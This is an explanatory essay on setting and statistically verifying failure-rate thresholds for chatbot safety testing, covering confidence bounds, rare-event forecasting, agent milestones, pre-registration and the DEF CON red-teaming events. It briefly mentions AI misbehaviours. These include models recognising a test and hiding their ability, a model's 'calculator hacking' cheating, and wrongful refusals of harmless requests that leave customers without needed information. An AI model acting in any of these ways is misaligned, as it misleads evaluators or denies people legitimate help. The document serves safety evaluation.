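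Wrongful refusals are usually less serious than the failures the filter prevents, so their threshold can be higher. But they can still hurt people, for example if the pharmacy chatbot refuses to quote the leaflet's paragraph on missed doses and a customer guesses what to do. The pharmacy could set one threshold for wrongful refusals in general and a stricter one for information that customers need urgently.

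Kaur mentions XSTest, which uses 250 safe prompts to check for exaggerated caution. Prompts that only look dangerous are good for finding wrongful refusals, but a system will probably refuse them more often than ordinary requests. To predict how many customers the system will turn away, testers also need a sample of ordinary requests.

Some evaluators now measure both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under attack. A combined score makes models easier to compare, but a release decision should consider the two error rates separately, because a low rate of refusing harmless requests could offset dangerous answers in the score. If no filter setting meets both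 thresholds, the developer has to improve the system or argue openly for changing one of them.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A failure rate describes the system's behaviour, not the harm that follows. Koessler and colleagues call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a risk threshold. For example, a company might say that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points (the figures are invented). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or stops a release. One example is the ability to help a beginner break into a well-protected network.

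All three kinds of threshold can work together. A model that can't provide useful information about attacking networks can answer many forbidden questions without adding much risk. Once it crosses the capability threshold, each failure matters more, and the developer needs a strict limit on the failure rate. A risk threshold helps the developer decide how strict that limit should be.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company derive its capability threshold from the harm it considers acceptable. The company would first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model, which maps the steps by which an AI model could contribute to the harm. It could then estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. The company could use the same risk model to set a failure-rate threshold, since one of the steps is a safeguard failing.

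The public ultimately cares about risk, and a risk threshold lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, it might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from persuasion. But a company can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can predict how criminals will behave. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. An estimated risk above the limit could still trigger extra tests or a report to the board or regulator.

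Thresholds based on ability alone leave out part of the risk, because the same ability is more dangerous when more people want to misuse it or when defences are weak. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises thresholds that depend only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. It argues for quantitative thresholds that also draw on evidence about attackers and victims, so that developers can tell when they are getting close to the limit.

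### Aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The large chatbot's limit of 1.4 in 100 million conversations is 14 times higher, but conversations and flight-hours aren't comparable units, and severe chatbot failures are usually much less deadly than the loss of a plane. At a rate of one in a billion conversations, the chatbot would have a severe failure about every 100 days.

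British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could, for example, refuse to release a system that fails on more than 1.4 in 10,000 forbidden requests, and keep improving one that passes until its failure rate falls below 1.4 in a million. Critics of the nuclear rule call it vague and argue that it can discourage innovation.

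The specific limits used in other industries are harder to apply to AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few appear to have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators did try, using aviation to estimate how much benefit should justify one expected death, but they measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor measure of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

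Aircraft engineers can calculate a new plane's chance of disaster from the failure rates of its parts and the backups that protect against those failures, so they don't have to fly it for a billion hours first. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, and the history of AI incidents is short, so estimates for AI rely heavily on risk models and expert judgement.

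### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably object that a figure such as 1.4 in 10,000 looks more precise than it is, because the developer guessed the tolerance and perhaps the share of harmful requests. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit such uncertainty to produce the risk estimate it wants and give that estimate "an added veneer of plausibility".

One reply is to publish the assumptions and a range of results. The table shows how the large chatbot's limit changes with the share of conversations that contain a forbidden request.

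| Share that ask | Requests per week | Tolerable rate per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 700 | 1.4 in 1,000 |

A developer who isn't sure which row is right can adopt the strictest limit until it has better data. Someone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to challenge, which they couldn't do if the policy required only that the risk be "low". For risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate separate steps, so that no one can easily steer the final figure.

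Unmeasured base rates are a more serious problem. A developer can sample its own traffic to estimate how often people ask for something forbidden, although disguised requests will be hard to count. Finding out how often a harmful answer leads to an injury or an attack is much harder. Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as contested and "largely unmeasured". Jackson and colleagues propose combining the available evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain factors by probabilities and updates them with new information. Their example is phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information or money). The method shows the uncertainty but can't replace missing data. The case for relying on a precise risk threshold is weak when most of the inputs are guesses.

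*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus, by a conflict with established risk management, and by poor implementation. The distinction helps here because the remedies differ. Estimating the unknown rate of harm from a rare weapon requires research. A developer that could sample its traffic but hasn't done so has an implementation problem, and the general difficulty of estimating AI risk doesn't excuse the omission.

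Criminals committed fraud before chatbots existed, so a threshold for fraud would normally limit the marginal risk, meaning the increase that a new model causes. The last objection is that this increase depends on the baseline the model is compared with. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If each company compares its model with the situation just before its release, all ten can meet a limit of one point, even though together they have added ten. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including competitors' expected models in the baseline, because each company could then use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

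Ratings of individual weaknesses drift in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. Its lowest score for capability gain means that a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that this score may mean something different in 2028 than in 2026, because the available models and tools will have changed.

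A company can prevent this drift by measuring every model against the same dated baseline and setting a second limit on the combined increase since then. The old baseline will become harder to reconstruct as AI spreads, and no company can enforce a combined limit on its competitors. Enforcing a limit across companies would need a regulator, which could also see the total risk that all the models add.

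## How many trials it takes to show that a threshold is met

Suppose the pharmacy chain decides that its chatbot may fail in at most 1% of trials. The test team runs 100 trials and finds no failures. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would also have no failures in about 13% of such tests, so the team may have been lucky.

To allow for luck, the team should compare the threshold with the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. After 100 trials without a failure, that bound is about 3%, so the chatbot hasn't passed.

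*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to control programs that learned by trial and error, such as those that might run a mobile phone network. A program qualifies for deployment only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the threshold. The paper stresses the difference between the threshold, which expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate, and the confidence level, which controls the uncertainty that comes from testing a finite sample.

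The rule presumes that a system is unsafe until a test shows otherwise. Under the opposite presumption, the pharmacy's chatbot would pass unless the team proved that its failure rate was above 1%. It could fail once in ten trials and still pass, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten trials. Like zero tolerance, this would favour the company that tests least. Because the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, a system can't pass a small test, even if it never fails.

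### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the team looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sheet (a test with no failures) would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

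$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, by an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. By exact calculation, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A system can also pass with some failures if the test has more trials. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the highest failure rate at which there is at least a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer.

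| Failures in the test | Trials needed for a 1% threshold | Trials needed for a 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The large chatbot's developer tolerates one severe failure a week, which sets a limit of 1.4 failures in 10,000 forbidden requests. To show that the chatbot meets this limit, the developer would need about 21,000 forbidden requests without a failure. If it tested ordinary conversations instead, it would need 210 million without a failure, or three weeks of the chatbot's traffic.

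Passing at 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate at or above the threshold would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If a developer submits many bad systems and few good ones, a large share of those that pass could still be bad.

### Good systems often fail a small test

A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% fails half as often as a 1% threshold allows. Its chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so it will fail the test about 78% of the time. Even a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% will fail the test about 26% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a chatbot needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,800 or lower.

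A system whose true failure rate is below the threshold is more likely to pass a larger test. With 2,000 trials, the pharmacy could allow up to 12 failures and still have an upper bound below 1%. The chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then pass about 79% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass only about 4% of the time. The 299-trial test requires the fewest trials, but it suits only systems whose failure rates are far below the threshold.

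Comparing two systems takes more trials than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. With 520 prompts per model, the number in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%.

### What a clean benchmark can establish

Kaur also works out how often a system would produce a clean sheet despite having a given failure rate.

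| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on a test the size of AdvBench is thus strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. After 520 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur argues that developers should publish that bound instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs.

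For very rare failures, the necessary test becomes too large to run. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio threshold τ to work out where this happens. If *r* is the acceptable failure rate divided by the dangerous one, and *N* is the largest number of trials anyone can afford, the lowest dangerous rate that a clean sheet can rule out to the required standard is

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

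With 100,000 trials, an acceptable rate half the dangerous one, and a τ of 0.5, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even 100,000 trials without a failure wouldn't halve the odds that the system is dangerous. With a stricter τ of 0.01, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms below the boundary, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper doesn't claim that chemical or biological weapons are among these harms.

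Kaur also claims that a run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a dangerous system fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, a run of 520 trials with no failures favours the acceptable system by a factor of about 14. One failure in 520 trials also favours the acceptable system, by a factor of about 7, because the dangerous one would be expected to fail five times. The comparison is more useful at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, where the two results point in opposite directions. One failure in 520 trials then favours the dangerous system by a factor of 1.5, and a run with none favours the acceptable one by only 1.3.

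The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

### Checking that the attack can find a failure

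Suppose a red team spends a week attacking a new model and gets nothing harmful. If the same attack would also have got nothing from a model known to be dangerous, the clean sheet proves nothing. In Kaur's notation, an attack succeeds with probability *q*₁ against a dangerous system and *q*₀ against an acceptable one. A clean sheet from *n* independent campaigns has the likelihood ratio

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

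If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, the ratio is 1 for any number of campaigns. This holds for an attack that never works and for one that works equally well against every system. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign favours the acceptable system by a factor of 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a dangerous rate of 0.1%. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns would favour the acceptable system by a factor of less than 9.

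Red teams can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, by running the attack on a reference model they know to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their attacks work on them. The control can still mislead if the new model, unlike the reference model, recognises the test and hides its ability. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because the team needs a model it knows to be acceptable.

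The attack success rates in Kaur's single-author paper are illustrative rather than measured, and its failure rates are assumptions based on scarce published estimates. Anyone can check the sample sizes, which follow from decades-old formulas, but the judgement that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms depends much more on the assumed rates. Of the eight test suites in the audit, seven have at least 299 items and none has as many as 2,995. The largest is a multiple-choice quiz and the smallest measures wrongful refusals, so neither counts harmful answers.

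### Prompts that fail together

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Responses to one prompt, or to several prompts written from the same template, tend to pass or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated trials. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual measure of this loss, the design effect, which dates from survey research in the 1960s:

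$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of trials in each cluster, such as the responses to one prompt. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clusters. When ρ is 0, the trials in a cluster are unrelated, and when ρ is 1, they all have the same outcome, so repeating a prompt adds no information.

Correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation (ρ) of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones. Refusals may be more or less correlated than names.

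Kaur warns against putting the reduced sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the pharmacy sends 30 prompts ten times each, ρ is 0.1, and the chatbot's true failure rate is 1%. If the 300 trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%. The beta-binomial model gives 12%, while using the reduced sample size of 158 gives 20%. Under the beta-binomial model, the pharmacy would need 43 prompts, or 430 responses, to bring the chance down to 5%.

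The choice of method also matters when some trials fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating confidence intervals in simulations with clustered questions. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

### Stopping a test early

Using the table's sample sizes one after another raises the chance of wrongly passing a chatbot. Suppose a team wants to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear, so it passes the chatbot after 299 trials with no failures, otherwise continues to 473 and allows one, and then to 628 and allows two. Each test on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1%, but the three together would pass it about 9.3% of the time because it gets three chances. Starting again after a failed test creates the same problem.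 *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the general point that many standard confidence bounds are valid only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance.

A sequential test corrects for repeated checking. One version, based on work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, uses a likelihood ratio. After each trial, the pharmacy calculates how much more likely its results would be if the chatbot failed 0.5% of the time than if it failed 1% of the time. The chatbot passes when this ratio reaches 20. If its true failure rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks.

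Under this rule, the chatbot needs 595 trials to pass if it has no failures, almost twice the minimum for a fixed test. Each failure adds about 139 trials. But if the team keeps testing, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% will eventually pass, after an average of about 1,900 trials, and one with a true failure rate of 0.1% will need an average of only about 690.

Some sequential methods are far more expensive when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of error that is valid at every sample size at once:

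$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

With δ at 5%, testing stops when the observed failure rate plus *rₙ* is no higher than the threshold, or when the observed rate minus *rₙ* is above it. For a 1% threshold, this formula requires about 32,000 trials even if none fails, because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would cause. Ray and Thakkar, who study ordinary programs, use a bound that adapts to the variation in the results, so it narrows faster when failures are rare.

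*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach in which testing stops when the estimate is precise enough. Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect them. The method suits a tester who wants to describe a system's performance, but it doesn't guarantee that an unsafe system will pass at most 5% of the time. It also requires that the test items be in random order and that the model not change during the test.

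### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Early stopping doesn't help much with a failure that happens once in 100,000 responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring such a rate reliably by plain sampling may take about a million responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose extrapolating from a much smaller test.

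Their method starts from the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that have produced only refusals can still have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion. The researchers use the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate how much higher the maximum will be when users send many more queries.

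For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

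They tested this on queries, generated by a language model, that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all scores.

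A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since the true rate could be 1 in 1,000 when the forecast is 1 in 10,000. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other wording. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that users send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test and don't adapt to the model's replies.

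In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) directly estimated how often a model produces any harmful response. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled harmful responses from the altered version, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

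They also tested forecasting on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. From a random 30% of these, they accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. This was much easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first and most requests probably had rewordings in both. New users could also change the risk greatly by wording requests differently. In the same data, the most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in a million to 19%.

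The assumption of a straight line may also be wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that many common distributions don't produce one, and that a kind of task too rare to appear in the test can make the forecast far too low. Fitting the line more carefully would not reveal that kind of task.

OpenAI has checked a different kind of forecast against real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in users' conversations with an earlier model, then counted the failures. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.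 Overall, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor, although it usually did better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

Replaying conversations avoids unrealistic prompts, but it can't measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that is the upper bound on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations with no failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method is less precise for rarer events, where extrapolation would be most useful and is hardest to check.

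### Agents that need several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent to complete several steps in order. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators may divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what evaluators can conclude from a test with no successes then depends on what progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

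The calculation uses a record from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. The target is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% probability of finishing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record is enough to show this for a campaign of 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record is enough for only 10 attempts.

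The reason is clearest when all four milestones have the same success probability, *p*. If *p* were about 8.8%, forty failures in a row would still have a 2.5% chance of occurring, so this record doesn't rule out a value that high. An agent that loses all its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of *p*⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could start at 166 places in a campaign of 169 attempts, so the total risk is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the chance of that already exceeds 1% at 11 attempts.

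For small probabilities and many attempts, the risk over *B* attempts at *k* milestones is approximately

$$Bp^k \quad\text{with a full reset, and}\quad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \quad\text{if the agent keeps its progress.}$$

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if the agent fully resets after each attempt, but multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 1,200 failed runs with a full reset and about 16 million with kept progress. The number falls in between for agents that save their work at only some milestones.

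A computer-assisted proof raises the limit for a full reset from 169 to 185 attempts, but a wrong assumption about resets matters far more. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the agent can keep files, passwords or running programs after a failed attempt.

Both limits also assume that the agent never does better in a real campaign than it did from the prepared states, whatever happened earlier. The test can't show whether this is true. An agent might learn from its failures, skip a milestone or find another route. The outcomes of its attempts might also depend on a common factor, such as a software flaw that makes every milestone easy whenever it is present. In that case, multiplying the four probabilities would greatly understate the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates based on milestones were lower than the agents' actual success rates on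 whole tasks.

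## Arguments for and against fixing the threshold before red teaming

A run of 299 trials without a failure shows that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time only if the testers chose the failure criterion, the threshold and the number of trials before they saw any results. A stronger claim is that a company should settle its policy and threshold before any red teaming begins. Feffer and colleagues lean towards this view in a list of questions for planning red-teaming exercises. They want organisers to state, before testing starts, which vulnerability the team is looking for and what "threshold of acceptable risk" applies to it.

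### Testers need to know what to look for

Suppose the pharmacy chain hires ten people and asks them only to find problems with its chatbot. Some will try to get it to recommend a dose, while others will look for rude replies or leaked customer records. If nobody reports a dose, the chain can't tell whether the chatbot avoided recommending doses or hardly anyone asked for one.

Open instructions don't guarantee a broad search either. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Most organisers set broad targets, such as "harmful" behaviour, hoping testers would explore different risks. But some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of risk because harmful outputs of that kind were easy to get.

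This is a good reason to give testers a written policy, but it doesn't support a numerical threshold. A tester trying to get a dose from the chatbot would do the same thing whether the limit was 1% or 0.1%. Testers also recognise some failures without instructions. A pharmacist who saw the chatbot recommend a double dose wouldn't need a policy to know that the reply was dangerous.

### Nobody can rule on a finding without a criterion

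Suppose the chatbot repeats the dose on a customer's own label, and the tester calls this a failure while the developer calls it good service. Without a written criterion, the developer will probably win the argument, even though it would have to fix the problem. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), an account of a public red-teaming event, concludes that nobody can show that a system violates its design intent unless the developer has stated that intent.

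The criterion must exist before anyone rules on an output, but it can be written after a tester finds that output. The chief pharmacist did not write the exception for label doses until such a reply came up. The order matters much more for a failure rate, because someone who writes the criterion after the test knows which version would let the system pass.

### Results can shape the standard

A chatbot that fails in 1% of trials has a 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets itself run the test up to ten times, with fresh prompts each time, and one pass is enough. The chance that this chatbot passes is then

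$$1-\left(1-0.99^{299}\right)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

| Tests allowed | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 72% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 92% | 40% | 2.4% |

Retesting also helps the good chatbot in the first column pass, so a company could defend it as a way to avoid rejecting safe systems. One larger test, such as 2,000 trials with up to 12 failures allowed, is a better way to do that. If the chain still wants ten attempts, it can require 528 trials without a failure in each one, which keeps the total chance of passing the 1% chatbot below 5%.

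Retesting is legitimate if the developers have improved the chatbot since the last test. But they may wrongly believe that a change has worked, and if the change before each retest is useless, the chatbot still has a 40% chance of passing.

Changing the criterion has a similar effect. If the managers can always excuse one failure, the 1% chatbot passes a single test about 20% of the time. If they can excuse two, it passes about 42% of the time, slightly worse than allowing ten tests. Some excuses are sound, as in the label dose example, but the chain should then apply the new rule in a fresh test.

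Moving the threshold after the test is an even more effective way to get a pass. After three failures in 299 trials, the upper confidence bound is about 2.6%, so a company can set the threshold at 3% and claim to have passed. A company that sets the threshold last can always choose one that it passes. This is the best argument for fixing the threshold first, and it applies to every test that ends in a pass or fail. It doesn't apply to a search for new kinds of failure, unless someone later reports the search as a pass.

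### Pre-registration in medicine

Medical researchers face the same temptation. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one will appear to improve is 64%, and researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can report that one as a success.

To prevent this, researchers register a trial before they enrol patients. They state the main outcome, the number of patients and the planned analysis, so readers can check whether the published paper follows the plan. Researchers can still explore the data for other effects, but readers will know that the trial wasn't designed to test them. Readers can also use the register to find trials that researchers began but never published. In red teaming, a register would let them see, for example, that a system had failed nine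 other tests when only one pass was reported.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for preregistration of uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. They propose that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers and arrange an independent review of each study's methods before data collection. They also want any claim of safety to rest on evidence that the effect falls within limits set in advance. A finding of no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because the study might have had too few participants to detect one.

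A developer who sees the registered prompts can train a chatbot to refuse them, whereas publishing the plan of a medical trial doesn't change the drug. To prevent this, a red team could publish its criterion, threshold and number of trials but keep the prompts sealed until the test is over.

### Nobody knows when to stop

A red team that finds nothing in its first week, or finds three failures, can either stop or keep testing. A company that hasn't decided in advance when to stop can end testing after a week with no failures and report that week's result. If it sets a threshold and a confidence level before testing, the team can calculate how many trials it needs or use a sequential test.

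That argument is convincing for a test that ends in a verdict, but the team must also fix the attempt budget, because the number of campaigns doesn't determine how long each attacker should keep trying. An exploratory team can stop for other reasons, such as running out of money or going a month without finding a new kind of failure. Stopping then does no harm unless someone presents the lack of new findings as proof of safety.

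### No action follows from a finding

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers made or proposed other changes, but often gave so little detail that outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes had worked. Examples of harmful behaviour became public in only three cases. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicting interests may stop internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams usually have no power to block one.

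These cases are no longer recent. They also come from public reports, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed. Kaur's 2026 review of public disclosures suggests that reporting is still poor.

Without a threshold, a company can still repair problems found in red teaming, but it has no agreed point at which findings are bad enough to delay a release. Setting a threshold establishes that point, though the company can still ignore or revise it.

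People can also misunderstand what red teaming proves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) discusses this "measurement challenge" after a workshop with participants from universities, government and companies. When a company promises to red team a model for safety, it is promising to measure how the model might fail, but people often hear a guarantee that the model will be safe. CSET argues that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none.

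CSET also writes that red teaming of language models, as testers currently practise it, can't produce quantifiable results about risk. That is true of an open-ended search, but a test with a defined trial, criterion and sample can put an upper bound on the failure rate under the tested conditions. CSET itself recommends steps towards this kind of test, asking organisers to state what an exercise is supposed to measure and, when they are testing safeguards, to include an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

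### DEF CON 2023, with 21 challenges and no threshold

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models misbehave. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges with a short rule for success in each. Some rules were precise, such as one that required the model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Another required only that the model "provide a harmful response". The slides give no acceptable failure rate for any challenge.

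Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. The graders accepted 2,702, or 42.3%. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, perhaps because the organisers left about 430 submissions out of the calculation.

Neither percentage is a failure rate. Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so both percentages partly measure how well they understood the rules. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, which reflects personal skill as well as the models' weaknesses. One challenge was to make a model get arithmetic wrong, so the total counts a wrong sum and a leaked card number equally.

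OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the organisers' final report, which describes further obstacles to comparing the models. The conversations weren't labelled with the company whose model had produced them. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. CyberScoop still concluded that the event had revealed "wide gaps" in the safety systems of models on the market. The event proved that many failures were possible, but without a threshold or a proper count of trials, it couldn't show that any particular product failed too often.

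### DEF CON 2024, with a model card as the standard

The next year, participants attacked a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that it departed from its model card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that one bad output was no longer enough because outputs are random, so participants had to prove that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad ones. AI Village's *Rubric*, published by a group behind the event, set three tests for each report: whether it described a violation of the card, whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound.

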